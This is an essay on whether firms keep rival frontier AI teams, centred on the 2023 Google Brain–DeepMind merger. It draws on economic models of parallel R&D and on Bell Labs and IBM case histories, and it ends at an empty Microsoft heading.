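# Rival research teams inside large technology firms and the 2023 merger of Google Brain and DeepMind

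## The two labs and the question their merger raises

For nine years, Google funded two artificial intelligence laboratories, Google Brain in California and DeepMind in London. In April 2023 its parent company, Alphabet, merged them into a single lab, Google DeepMind. Large technology firms have at times had two of their own teams working on the same problem, and have eventually had to decide what to do with them. This merger is a recent and very expensive example, and it raises the question of whether any company with strong competitors can keep funding two teams at the leading edge of AI.

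Google Brain began in 2011 as a collaboration between two Google researchers, Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado, and the Stanford professor Andrew Ng. It became the main AI group in Google Research, the company's general research division in Mountain View. Its engineers built TensorFlow, a software library for training neural networks, and in 2017 its researchers introduced the transformer, the design used in almost every large language model since.

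Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general-purpose AI. Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400m, according to The Next Web. Its best-known systems are AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

On 20 April 2023 Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, told employees that Brain and DeepMind would merge into one unit led by Hassabis. Pichai and Hassabis wrote in *Google DeepMind* that Dean would become Google's Chief Scientist, serving both the new unit and Google Research. Dean's first big project was a series of multimodal models (models that handle images or sound as well as text), which Google later released as Gemini. Google Research continued without Brain under James Manyika, working on subjects such as algorithms, privacy, quantum computing and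 health. In a separate note to his staff, *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) asked for more speed and simpler decisions, and announced a Scientific Board under DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu to oversee the research. The press saw the merger as a response to OpenAI, which had released its chatbot ChatGPT the previous November. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I*, described it as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind. Hassabis ran the merged lab until August 2026, when Kavukcuoglu took over its daily operations, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*.

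### What it takes to make a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the best general capability of its time, though definitions vary. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists definitions based on capability relative to other models, capability together with danger, and the amount of computation used in training. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit define a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines it by capability, sets no fixed threshold for size or computation, and treats the boundary as moving.

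For whoever pays for a lab, the important thing about the frontier is that it keeps moving. Reaching it once is worth little, because the same model will probably be behind it a year later. The owner of two frontier labs has to pay twice for each generation of models.

The largest expense is compute, the computing capacity used to train, test and run AI models. It requires specialised chips, data centres to house them, and electricity. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the compute used to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Labs divide their compute among serving customers, research that makes models stronger and research that makes them safer, so compute used for one is unavailable for the others.

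A training run is a single computation that produces a model. Most of the computation happens in pre-training, when an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its mistakes on an enormous quantity of text, images or other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training, which refines the model, needs less compute but much more human labour. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

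Before a training run starts, someone has to choose its recipe, which covers the model's size, data, architecture and training method. The recipe also sets how to split a fixed budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and gets a reward when they work. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) worked out the best split for a range of small models. The best share for reinforcement learning was about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and about 28% for one with 680 million. The best split at one size is therefore slightly off at another, and all these models are far smaller than the ones frontier labs train.

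How much the recipe matters is visible in *No Second Run* (2026), a technical report from SII and Xinxu AI on training a model of 30 billion parameters. The developers made two trial runs, stopped them early, and then made the full run, which took in 11.8 trillion tokens (fragments of words) as part of a three-month project. All three attempts passed the mark of one trillion tokens, so they are comparable at that point. The average score on 22 tests there was 47.78 in the first trial, 51.96 in the second and 56.83 in the main run. The amount of training was the same each time; the data, the settings and the number of undiscovered bugs differed. (These changed together, so nobody can say how much each contributed.)

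Researchers disagree about whether an owner can find the better recipe with cheap, small experiments and skip the expensive comparison, and the answer bears directly on whether having two teams makes sense. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* fitted a formula that scores any hypothetical recipe without running it, and its predictions tracked the measured results closely within the range of its small models. The *No Second Run* developers don't trust such formulas far outside their range, because small choices in the fitting shift the answer and the shift grows with scale. Once a question mixes architecture, data and infrastructure, they argue, a test good enough to settle it costs as much as the run itself. If the formulas work, an owner can let two teams compete with small models and then pay for one big run. Otherwise, a real contest between the teams requires two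 big runs.

While a large training run lasts, its chips can't answer customers' questions, test a safety method or train somebody else's model. The developer can pause the run and lend the chips out, but then the model arrives later, which a company in a race is trying to avoid. The owner still has the chips after the run but has lost months of their use, and a second run at full scale needs either another set of chips or more months on the same ones.

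The run also ties up people. The *No Second Run* project had separate teams for data, infrastructure, training and evaluation, and the hardest problems involved more than one of them. In one case, training measurements showed that the model was distributing work badly among its internal parts. The cause was a change in the infrastructure code that interacted with the training team's settings, so no single team could have traced it alone. The developers went through more than 130 versions of the infrastructure code during the project, and someone who understands a late version is not free to help another lab with an early version of its own.

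That evidence comes from a modest run of hundreds of thousands of chip-hours, whereas ten thousand chips running for a month provide more than seven million. A frontier run should therefore be harder to repeat, though how much harder is unclear from the report. On the other hand, the developers used AI agents to read the measurements and look for causes, and credit them with five such cross-team diagnoses in about a month. If that carries over to larger runs, a second team may need fewer scarce people than it did in 2023, but it would still need the chips.

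### Parallel teams, separate products and a company left alone

Parallel teams are two or more teams under one owner that work on the same problem at the same time. Selection is the owner's decision to back one of them and to stop, merge or redirect the others. An owner with parallel teams knows from the start that some of the work will probably be wasted, and hopes that having a choice is worth it.

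Two other arrangements can look like this one. A firm may offer two products to different customers, in which case it doesn't need to choose between them. Google did this in the autumn of 2026 with four versions of Gemini, named Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, for different uses; Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) mentions faster responses and advanced research among them. A firm may also buy a company and let it run itself, with its own managers, city and goals. If the company's work overlaps with something in-house, the overlap may be unplanned, with nobody in charge of it.

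A quick way to tell whether two teams are parallel is to ask whether one team's complete success would make the other's work mostly redundant. If the other team's product would still sell, the teams aren't parallel.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and largely left it alone. At the time of the merger, Silicon UK's *Alphabet To Merge AI Units Deepmind And Google Brain* still described it as an independent unit, one of Alphabet's "other bets" (ventures outside Google proper). But its independence had limits. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Google has merged its DeepMind subsidiary with Google Research's Brain division*, Google in 2021 turned down a request from DeepMind's founders for the legal structure of a nonprofit, and increasingly pushed the lab to release products.

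The same article calls the two labs rivals that competed for attention and resources, but any two departments compete for a budget, so that alone doesn't make them parallel teams. For much of the period they worked in the same field but had different jobs. DeepMind leaned towards long-term research, while Brain put more weight on turning its work into products. The term "parallel teams" fits much better by 2022, when each lab was training its own large language models. It stopped fitting in early 2023, when they began to build Gemini together. In his note of 20 April, Hassabis mentions months of earlier coordination, so the selection, or the start of it, came somewhat before the announcement.

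Google does not seem to have set up the two labs to compete. Google Brain grew inside the company, DeepMind was acquired, and their work converged as demand for language models grew. The merger is therefore weaker evidence about rival teams than it looks, because a company that never chose to have two teams may give one up more readily than a company that did.

It is also unclear which lab the selection favoured. DeepMind did well on the organisation chart. Its leader, Hassabis, ran the new unit, and Zoubin Ghahramani, one of Brain's leaders, joined a research leadership that reported to DeepMind's Kavukcuoglu. But Dean, from Brain, was chosen to lead the most important technical projects with Hassabis.

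### The claim and what would count against it

The merger suggests a general claim: one owner under pressure from strong outside rivals will not keep two frontier AI teams.

A frontier team here means one that makes its own frontier model, with its own recipe and training run, so two groups that refine the same pre-trained model don't count. Competition inside a firm takes few resources at the refinement stage. *No Second Run* contrasts tens or hundreds of full-length trials in post-training with a single one in pre-training. The claim also needs a time limit, because every team ends eventually and a prediction that two teams will someday become one can't fail. A few generations of models, or roughly two or three years, seems fair.

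The claim is about what owners do, so the merged lab's performance is mostly irrelevant to it. Nolan's August 2026 account describes a flagship Gemini model running months late and senior researchers leaving for OpenAI and Anthropic. By the end of November, Mint was reporting that Google had regained ground. Either report might help us judge whether the merger was wise, but not whether another owner in Alphabet's position would have done the same. The lab's performance would have been relevant to that question if Alphabet had reacted to the bad months by splitting the lab again.

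Evidence from other firms would support the claim best, especially if several companies had two frontier teams and each merged them within a couple of years of a rival pulling ahead. Inside Alphabet, there is some evidence that divided compute drove the decision. On the podcast Latent Space, Dean recalled writing in a one-page memo that "we were being stupid by fragmenting our resources". His account deserves some discount because his side had won the argument, but it gives a more specific reason than the talk of focus in the public announcement. It also fits that, a year after the merger, Pichai announced in Google's *Building for our AI future* a further consolidation of the teams that build models.

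The clearest counterexample would be a firm with strong rivals that kept two frontier teams, each with its own training runs, through several generations. The merger also wouldn't support the claim if Alphabet mainly wanted control over DeepMind, an expensive London subsidiary that had been asking for autonomy, and duplication was just a convenient reason to give. The history of firms without serious competitors matters as well. If they also closed or merged their parallel teams after a few years, outside competition doesn't explain the pattern, and the cause is probably something more ordinary, such as budgets.

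The public record also overrepresents mergers. Companies announce them, whereas two teams that continue side by side make no news, and a company may prefer that its competitors not know about the second one. A count of known cases will therefore make the claim look somewhat stronger than it is.

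## When two teams are worth more than one

Merging two teams saves the cost of one, so the decision depends on how much the second team is worth. Economists developed a way to estimate that value in the 1950s, when the US Air Force was paying for missiles and aircraft that nobody yet knew how to build.

Air Force planners tried to specify a whole weapon before anyone began developing it. Economists at RAND, a research organisation that studied Air Force policy, thought this was a mistake because early estimates of how a design would turn out were unreliable. One of them, Richard Nelson, turned the objection into a mathematical model. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he recommended starting several projects in the early, cheap part of a programme and dropping the weaker ones as the estimates improved.

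Nelson's advice came with conditions. The advance has to be large, since engineers can usually predict how a small improvement will go. It has to be uncertain which approach is best, or the owner could simply pick that one. The early stages have to be cheap compared with the whole programme, because the owner pays for several of them and abandons most. According to *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011), Nelson thought that an owner in no hurry should do more background research before developing anything.

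Frontier AI meets the conditions on the size of the advance and on uncertainty fairly well. When researchers argue about small trial runs, they are disputing whether it also has a cheap early stage.

### Nelson's fighter

Nelson published a journal version in 1961, with a fighter aircraft as the example, and Scherer (2011) later reworked it in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. Building and test-flying one prototype costs $10m and takes 20 months, and the tests show whether the design is good or poor. A good design needs another $50m and 20 months to finish, and a poor one needs another $100m and 50 months. Each design has a 40% chance of being good. If several are good, the Air Force picks one of them at random, and if none is, it finishes a poor one.

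With a single prototype, the expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = $90m. With two, the chance that both are poor is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so the expected cost is 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = $88m. The second prototype saves $2m on average, and the aircraft arrives seven months sooner. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile programme, once insisted to researchers that the quickest way to develop a weapon was also the cheapest, which is true here of the choice between one prototype and two.

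Scherer pointed out that Nelson left out an obvious alternative. The Air Force could build one prototype, test it, and build another only if the first is poor. The table compares this with starting several prototypes at once. Its last column adds the cost of delay, which Nelson put at $1m a month.

| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0m | 58.0 months | $148.0m |
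| Two at once | $88.0m | 50.8 months | $138.8m |
| Three at once | $90.8m | 46.5 months | $137.3m |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4m | 65.7 months | $146.1m |

Building prototypes one after another costs the least money but takes the longest. If each month of delay costs $1m, building three at once is the best choice. If it costs half that, building them in turn narrowly beats every other option in the table. The argument for parallel teams is therefore largely about speed, and it gets stronger when the company has outside rivals.

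### The value of one more team

In Nelson's example, the Air Force always gets an aircraft in the end. In a harder case, each team either succeeds or fails, and the owner needs only one success. If n teams work independently and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n, because they all fail with probability (1 − p)^n.

An extra team changes the result only if it succeeds and all the others fail. If each team independently has a probability p of success, the chance of this for the nth team is p(1 − p)^(n−1). The team is worth funding as long as this chance, multiplied by the value of success, exceeds the team's cost.

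Suppose each team costs 10 and has an independent 0.4 chance of success, and the prize is worth 100. The first team adds 40 in expected value, the second 24, the third 14.4 and the fourth 8.6. The owner should pay for only three teams, because the fourth adds less than it costs. Four teams would still be profitable overall, since they cost 40 and bring in 87 on average, so an owner who checks only whether the whole effort makes money will pay for too many.

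The best number of teams depends heavily on each team's chance of success. If the prize is worth 1,000 instead of 100, eight teams are worth funding at p = 0.4, but only two at p = 0.9, because the second team already makes success nearly certain. At p = 0.05, as many as 32 are worth funding. Low odds justify many teams, provided the prize is big enough to justify even one. Lenfle reports that RAND's researchers concluded that extra attempts add little beyond three or four, which is about right for middling odds and modest prizes but not in general.

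Scherer, an economist at Harvard, looked at when to make the attempts as well as how many to make. In his main case an attempt costs $1,000, takes a year and has a 1% chance of success, roughly the situation in early drug research. A success brings in $25,000 a year until year 25, and he discounted future money at 6% a year. He then found the most profitable plan for making all the attempts in one year, and for spreading them over two, three or four years and stopping after a success.

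| Attempts spread over | Most attempts the plan allows | Chance of success | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 108 | 66% | 1.00 years |
| Two years | 174 | 83% | 1.42 years |
| Three years | 222 | 89% | 1.70 years |
| Four years | 264 | 93% | 1.92 years |

The two-year plan was substantially more profitable than the one-year plan, because an early success lets the firm cancel the later attempts and save their cost. Extending the plan to three or four years added little. Scherer also found that larger benefits justify more attempts, and that the number of attempts affected profit more than the exact schedule did.

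These are hundreds of cheap experiments, so they don't show whether a technology company should pay for two training runs at hundreds of millions of dollars each. But they suggest that the usual choice between one team and two is too narrow, because an owner can start with one team and add another if the first is struggling. Scherer's results favour at least some staggering of this kind when delay isn't ruinous.

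Scherer's earlier work, from 1966, adds that running projects one after another becomes more attractive if lessons from one can be used in the next, while running them at the same time becomes more attractive if teams can learn from each other as they work. Two labs under one owner could in principle share results every week, which two competing companies would not do. However, the more the labs share, the more likely they are to make the same mistakes.

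The success formula also assumes that funding a second team doesn't hurt the first, which is false when the two share a fixed compute budget.

### Teams that fail together

The formula is only correct if the teams' failures are unrelated, which is unlikely for two teams in the same company. They read the same papers, use similar chips and answer to the same executives. A single cause, such as a wrong assumption they share, could make both fail at once.

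The same example, with a prize of 100 and a cost of 10 per team, can include a 30% chance of a failure that all teams share. If each team's overall chance of success stays at 0.4, its chance in the other 70% of cases must be 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57. The first team is still worth 40. The second adds 0.7 × 0.57 × 0.43 × 100, or about 17. The third adds about 7, which is less than its cost, so only two teams are worth funding. No number of teams can raise the chance of success above 70%.

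An owner could easily miss this, because each team, judged alone, looks exactly as good as it did before. The difference is in how often both teams fail together, and a company that has run only a few such projects has almost no data on that.

Two teams help when their approaches really differ. Nelson's illustration was the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, and Lenfle's history of it contains a good example. At the Los Alamos laboratory, the leading design for a plutonium bomb was a gun that fired one piece of plutonium into another. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, also put a small group on a backup called implosion, in which explosives crush a plutonium core from all sides.

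In April 1944 Los Alamos received its first plutonium from a reactor. Its atoms split spontaneously at five times the rate of those in earlier samples. In a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of plutonium into another, the chain reaction would begin before the pieces met and the bomb would fizzle. By July the scientists had concluded that a plutonium gun would never work. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion in two weeks, and the project successfully tested an implosion bomb a year later.

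A second team working on a better plutonium gun would have been useless, however talented, because the same property of plutonium would have made its design fail too. The implosion group was valuable because it was pursuing a different design. Two AI labs that both train large transformers on similar text are somewhat like two gun teams. Their training recipes would still differ in many important details, so a second lab could protect its owner against a bad recipe but not against a flaw in the whole approach.

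The number of teams is therefore a poor measure of how well an owner has hedged. Kesapradist simulated product development in a 2006 MIT master's thesis, *A model for exploration of factors affecting parallel research and development strategies*, and found that the variety of the alternatives matters, as well as their number and how long they run before the choice. A simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions, but this result agrees with the arithmetic.

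The Manhattan Project also suggests that parallel work doesn't have to end with one winner. Its leaders at first treated several methods of enriching uranium as competitors. In 1944, when none of them was working well enough, they added a method they had earlier rejected and connected the methods in a chain, so that the slightly enriched output of one plant fed the next.

Lenfle argues that researchers had missed this option of combining approaches. He also explains why it was easy here. Every plant produced the same material, so none of them had to be redesigned. The parts of an AI recipe interact much more, and two labs can't pour one half-trained model into another in the same way. (The project also had nearly unlimited money and a war to win, so it is a better guide to what parallel teams can do than to whether they are worth the price.)

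### Keeping the better result

Success in building an AI model is usually a matter of degree, so a company with two teams can keep the better of their models. This is a second reason to have two teams, and it applies even if both are certain to produce something usable.

If the quality of each team's result is an independent draw from the same normal distribution, the better of two results is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean (exactly 1/√π). This is because the better result is above the average of the two by half the gap between them, and that gap averages about 1.13 standard deviations. The best result from three teams averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best from four averages 1.03, so each further team adds less.

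If the teams have a lot in common, the gain shrinks. When half of the variance comes from causes that affect both teams equally, the better of two is on average only 0.40 standard deviations above the mean. The gain also depends on the size of the standard deviation. If any competent team would produce nearly the same model, having two to choose from is worth very little.

Commercial results are spread much more unevenly than in a bell curve. Scherer cites evidence that the most profitable tenth of innovations earns between 48% and 93% of all profits. To see how this changes the number of projects worth trying, he imagined a dartboard with 100 cells, most holding small payoffs and a few holding enormous ones. Each dart stood for a project and landed on a random cell, and a second dart in the same cell earned nothing. He ran the experiment 40 times, with new payoffs each time.

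When a dart cost $4,000 or less, throwing at least 100 was most profitable, even though about 36 of 100 darts landed in cells that an earlier dart had hit. At $6,000 the best number was 50, for an average profit of about $150,000. At $8,000 it was 20. Scherer warns that lucky throws distorted these figures. When the average project barely breaks even, he is confident only that the best number lies between 15 and 40.

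In general, expensive attempts should be few, even when a rare success would be very valuable, and frontier models are among the most expensive attempts. Scherer's model also assumes that darts land independently, but he notes that a single organisation may favour certain broad approaches. Its darts would then hit the same cells more often and earn less.

### Choosing early

An owner doesn't have to finish both projects to get most of this benefit. Suppose a whole project costs 1 unit, and the first 0.1 pays for a test whose results correlate at 0.8 with final quality. Testing three approaches and finishing only the most promising costs 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 units, for an expected gain of 0.8 × 0.85, or 0.68 standard deviations. Finishing two approaches costs 2 units and gains 0.56, so early selection gets a better expected result for 40% less money.

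DuPont followed this pattern in its search for nylon, trying many options cheaply and spending heavily on only a few. Scherer writes that its chemists made 81 compounds of the right type in 1934 and took five into further experiments.

All of this depends on how well the test predicts final quality. If the correlation is 0.3 instead of 0.8, the three-way contest gains only 0.25 standard deviations, and the owner will often drop the team that would have won. The Manhattan Project's leaders worried about this in 1942, when five methods of separating uranium looked equally promising. James Conant, one of the officials in charge, warned that discarding some of them then might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

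Noisy tests also weaken the case for running tests in parallel. *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, a mathematical model of product design, weighs the speed of parallel tests against the chance to learn from one test before designing the next. In the model, the best plan relies less on parallel testing when noise or artificial conditions make tests imperfect. For AI, the reliability of small-scale experiments therefore affects both how early an owner can choose between two teams and how much it gains from running both.

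There is less evidence from real projects than there is theory. William Abernathy and Richard Rosenbloom, who taught at business schools, did some of the earliest work. Their 1968 paper, *Parallel and sequential R&D strategies*, applied a simple model of the choice between parallel and sequential work to 14 projects. Their 1969 study, *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, combined studies of actual projects with a computer simulation of the choice managers face. It found that managers could realistically collect the economic data needed for the decision, and suggested that ignoring the data was costly. This is a good reason to do the calculations before adding or cutting a team, but it doesn't show that parallel teams usually beat a single one.

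*Some issues concerning the effectiveness of parallel strategies in R&D projects* (Abernathy, 1971) estimated how quickly people on such projects learn which approach is better. The rate of learning that best explained the choices and outcomes in 21 real projects was fairly slow. The method is indirect, and the slow rate might partly reflect managers' reluctance to give up a favourite approach. But if the owner of two AI labs also learns slowly, it will have to pay for much of both projects before it can choose well, so early selection will save far less than in the example above.

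## How Bell Labs, IBM and Microsoft chose between rival teams

Nelson and Scherer imagined an owner who deliberately starts rival projects, compares their results and drops the weaker ones. Bell Labs, IBM and Microsoft all had teams whose work overlapped, but usually nobody had planned it. Authority, sales and hurt feelings often affected how the overlap ended as much as test results did.

### Bell Labs

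Bell Labs was the research arm of AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system as a regulated monopoly. Telephone customers paid for the research through their bills. AT&T could wait years for a result without worrying that a competitor would win its customers while two of its researchers interfered with each other's work.

In 1945 Mervin Kelly, the executive vice president of Bell Labs, backed a new group in solid-state physics. One of its aims, according to the Computer History Museum's *1947*, was to replace the unreliable vacuum tubes and mechanical switches in the telephone network. William Shockley led the work on semiconductors, materials that conduct electricity better than glass but worse than copper. That April he proposed an amplifier in which an electric field would control the current through a thin film of semiconductor, but the design failed. By the following March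 the theorist John Bardeen, who had joined in October, proposed that electrons were getting stuck at the surface and shielding the interior from the field.

The experimenter Walter Brattain and the chemist Robert Gibney found a way around this in November 1947. A month later Bardeen and Brattain had a working amplifier, the point-contact transistor, with two closely spaced gold contacts pressing on a slab of germanium.

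Shockley was glad for the group but frustrated that he wasn't one of the inventors. He began working alone on a different design. In some semiconductors electrons carry most of the current, and in others "holes" (places where an electron is missing) do. His design sandwiched a layer of one type between two layers of the other, so that a small voltage on the middle layer would control the current through all three. He wrote down a first version in a Chicago hotel room on New Year's Eve and a much better one at home on 23 January 1948, and the design became the junction transistor.

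It isn't clear how secret Shockley kept this work. *The Break from Bell* (Hoddeson, 2002) describes him hiding it from his group until 18 February, when a colleague demonstrated a transistor with its contacts on opposite sides of the germanium. Shockley realised that Bardeen would quickly see what this implied, so he stood up and presented his own design. But *Minority Carriers and the First Two Transistors* (Riordan and Hoddeson, 1997) found from the laboratory notebooks that Shockley had mailed his hotel-room pages to Bell Labs, where Bardeen signed them as a witness. So Bardeen saw at least the first version at some point, although it lacked the idea that made the later one work.

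The managers' behaviour is better documented. Kelly told Bardeen and Brattain to drop everything else and help the lawyers draft patents, which left Shockley free to develop his design. Shockley told each of them that he could write a patent covering the whole invention himself. But Bell's lawyers discovered that someone else had already patented his original field-effect idea, so they based the application on Bardeen and Brattain's device. Shockley then barred the two from working on the junction transistor, and in autumn 1948 he moved them to another floor to study surface effects in the point-contact device. Riordan told PBS he thought Shockley probably knew this was a dead end.

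Bardeen complained to Ralph Bown, the director of research. Bown assured him that the difficulties would pass, and later turned down his request for a theory group of his own. Management didn't act until March 1951, when Bardeen and Brattain told Shockley's new boss, James Fisk, that they would no longer report to Shockley. Within days, Fisk split the group in two and put them in the half that Shockley didn't run. It was too late to keep Bardeen, who left for the University of Illinois. He had written to Kelly that he could contribute to the experiments only by competing with his supervisor. In 1950, shut out of the transistor work, he had gone back to the problem of superconductivity, and his solution later won him a second Nobel Prize.

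AT&T hadn't planned two transistor teams. Both devices came out of the programme that Kelly started in 1945, and the Computer History Museum's *1948* attributes Shockley's burst of work partly to professional jealousy. It also says he recognised that the delicate point contacts would be hard to manufacture reliably, which gave him a good technical reason to look for an alternative. He was right, and according to Riordan and Hoddeson, the point-contact transistor had almost no commercial effect in its first decade. Only Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, seriously tried to make it in quantity. The junction transistor launched the semiconductor industry.

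AT&T's managers do not deserve credit for choosing the better device, because they never compared the two. They left the decision to Shockley, who had a competing design that happened to be better. If his design had been worse, the arrangement would have given it the same advantages, and Bardeen would still have been unable to work on the alternative.

Bell Labs' work on long-distance transmission was more orderly. For decades it developed the millimetre waveguide, a hollow metal pipe that carries very short radio waves, as the next generation of trunk line. Glass fibre absorbed far too much light to compete until 1970, when Corning, an outside glassmaker, produced a much clearer fibre. Bell Labs then expanded its own fibre research while the waveguide team carried on to a field trial in New Jersey in the mid-1970s. The waveguide worked, but fibre looked likely to be cheaper, and AT&T never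 put the waveguide into commercial service. The two efforts overlapped for only a few years, after a discovery elsewhere, so this is closer to one technology succeeding another than to a contest. As a monopoly, AT&T could afford to finish testing something it might not need.

The 1984 break-up of AT&T, which settled a government antitrust case, produced another overlap. AT&T kept Bell Labs, while the seven regional telephone companies that separated from it jointly owned a new laboratory, Bellcore, which took on many Bell Labs staff. The two laboratories shared some interests, but they had different owners, so they weren't rival teams within one company and nobody was in a position to choose between them.

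### IBM

IBM had more overlap between teams than Bell Labs and deliberately eliminated much of it. Around 1960 it divided computer development mainly by price. According to Network Computing, the General Products Division in Endicott, New York, made computers that rented for about $10,000 a month or less, and the Data Systems Division in Poughkeepsie made the more expensive ones. The laboratory at Hursley in England was designing a small scientific computer called Scamp. IBM paid for all of this, but the divisions had a lot of freedom in how they spent the money. Sir John Fairclough, who managed Scamp, recalled in the Computer Conservation Society's *Resurrection* (1999) that five or six divisions were developing computers for supposedly separate markets that actually overlapped.

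IBM ended up with seven incompatible families of computers in ten years, according to Invention & Technology's *The Ancient History of System/360*. A business that outgrew one computer had to rewrite its programs for the next, even if it stayed with IBM.

In January 1961 the Poughkeepsie division was about to announce another computer line, the 8000 series, under Frederick Brooks. T. Vincent Learson, the executive responsible for both divisions, disliked the plan because the designers had settled for older circuits under pressure from the sales force, and the computers in the series would not be compatible with one another. Learson put Bob Evans, who had been running computer development at Endicott, above Brooks and told him to build the 8000 if it was right and, if it wasn't, to do whatever was right instead.

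Evans decided it was wrong and wanted one compatible line for the whole company. Brooks objected that this would cause a delay of at least two years. They fought for months and took the dispute to the Corporate Management Committee twice. Brooks won the first time and Evans the second. Evans offered Brooks the job of running the new line, and Brooks was astonished by the offer but accepted it. Many years later, he said that Evans had been right.

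That left Endicott, whose 1401 was IBM's great commercial success and whose manager, John Haanstra, seemed likely to develop a successor independently. Evans needed him because the small computers would sell in the largest numbers, and IBM couldn't justify automating production of the new circuits without those sales. In October 1961 Donald Spaulding, who ran Learson's staff, proposed a secret task force of thirteen people from across the company, called SPREAD, and made Haanstra its chairman. Evans admitted afterwards that its real purpose was to get Haanstra's name on the plan. When IBM promoted Haanstra partway through, Evans took over, but Haanstra still presented the report to senior management in January 1962.

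Peter Titman, who prepared for the new computers at IBM in Britain, gave a similar account in the Computer Conservation Society's *Resurrection* (1998). He said the people who set up the committee had a very good idea of what they wanted it to conclude. IBM's leaders had largely made the selection before the committee met. The committee worked out the technical rules and got the losing side to commit to them publicly, which was just as useful.

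According to History of Computer Communications, the SPREAD report put the cost of programming at $125m, when IBM was spending $10m a year on it. After the discussion, Learson said, "All right, we'll do it." The whole project, which became System/360, cost about $5bn.

IBM's managers handled the losing teams with some care. When they shelved Scamp along with most other computers in development, Fairclough was so angry that he threatened to resign. IBM offered him a place on SPREAD, and his family flew to America ten days later. He then returned to Hursley to manage the System/360 Model 40, as the IEEE Computer Society's *John W. Fairclough* records. His engineers redesigned Scamp's read-only memory for the Model 40. IBM kept the Hursley, Endicott and Poughkeepsie laboratories open. Brooks asked each to define part of the common design on behalf of all of them, and Hursley got the arithmetic.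 Fairclough thought this turned rival groups into a team, although he found having two sets of bosses stressful.

The task force made an exception for a cheaper version of the 1401, which was nearly ready and would give IBM more time. It also had doubts about its central idea, that every computer should be compatible with every other. Its report did not promise full compatibility because nobody knew whether the smallest computer could include all the necessary features and still be cheap enough. Fairclough said that this reservation never appeared in a presentation again.

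After IBM had settled on a single line of computers, it also held the sort of contest that Nelson would have recommended. In early 1962 Brooks asked thirteen engineering teams to submit competing designs for the line. Gerrit Blaauw's entry beat Gene Amdahl's, mainly because it used an eight-bit byte and Amdahl's used a six-bit one. Eight bits allow 256 different characters instead of 64, which made System/360 useful for more kinds of work and more alphabets. Both men had independently found the same way to shorten memory addresses, which Brooks thought made compatibility possible. Their agreement probably gave him more confidence in the idea, but on that point the second entry added little else. The contest was cheap because IBM didn't have to build a computer from each design.

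Consolidation also caused problems. By the end of 1963 the programming group was proposing four operating systems for different sizes of computer, with little compatibility among them, so the problem SPREAD had solved in hardware was returning in software. IBM dropped that plan and started on a single system, OS/360, which was so complex that it was still full of bugs months after the announcement. Sharing one design also meant that anything left out was missing from the whole line. IBM left out a feature that would have made it easier for many users to share a computer at once, because its experts, after visiting MIT, concluded that adding it would take too long and cost too much. General Electric listened to MIT, and both MIT and Bell Labs bought its computers. A second IBM line might have included the feature. But System/360 sold so well elsewhere that it helped drive General Electric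 out of the computer business by 1970.

Outside rivals do not seem to have caused IBM's choice. Invention & Technology mentions stiff competition from General Electric, Honeywell and others, but its best example came too late. It says Haanstra was worried in 1961 by the Honeywell 200, a cheaper computer that could run programs written for the 1401. Honeywell announced the 200 in December 1963, almost two years after the SPREAD report, when IBM had long since chosen. Titman also told the Computer Conservation Society that the 200's effect came at the end of 1963. The 200 did change the launch. Thomas Watson Jr., who ran IBM, demanded an answer within 90 days, so the engineers made the new computers imitate the old ones, and IBM announced the whole line at once on 7 April 1964 instead of a few models at a time.

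Titman found it remarkable that IBM changed course when it was so strong. By the end of 1964 it had sold 13,000 of its 1401 computers. He attributed the decision to pressure from inside the company and from customers. Firms such as ICI wanted the same computers in all their offices. IBM had to train its staff on one incompatible system after another, and the programming effort was multiplying. Development money went to the big scientific computers even though the revenue came from the 1401. IBM also says in its own history that the separate lines were becoming increasingly difficult to maintain and update.

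These reasons only partly resemble the case for merging two AI labs. IBM's duplication got more expensive with every computer it sold, because each incompatible line needed its own software, engineers and training for as long as customers used it. An AI model needs much less lasting support, and a customer can usually move to another one without rewriting everything. IBM's teams also didn't have to divide a scarce resource, as two AI labs divide compute. The company hired 25,000 people in 1966 alone. The better parallel is Evans's point that IBM was spending most of its development resources on variations of the central processor and neglecting everything else that made a computer useful. Dean made a similar complaint about fragmented resources at Google.

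IBM also merged the designs but kept the laboratories. Hursley, whose computer IBM had cancelled, went on to build the first of the System/360 computers. This counts against using System/360 as an argument for closing or combining teams.

### Microsoft

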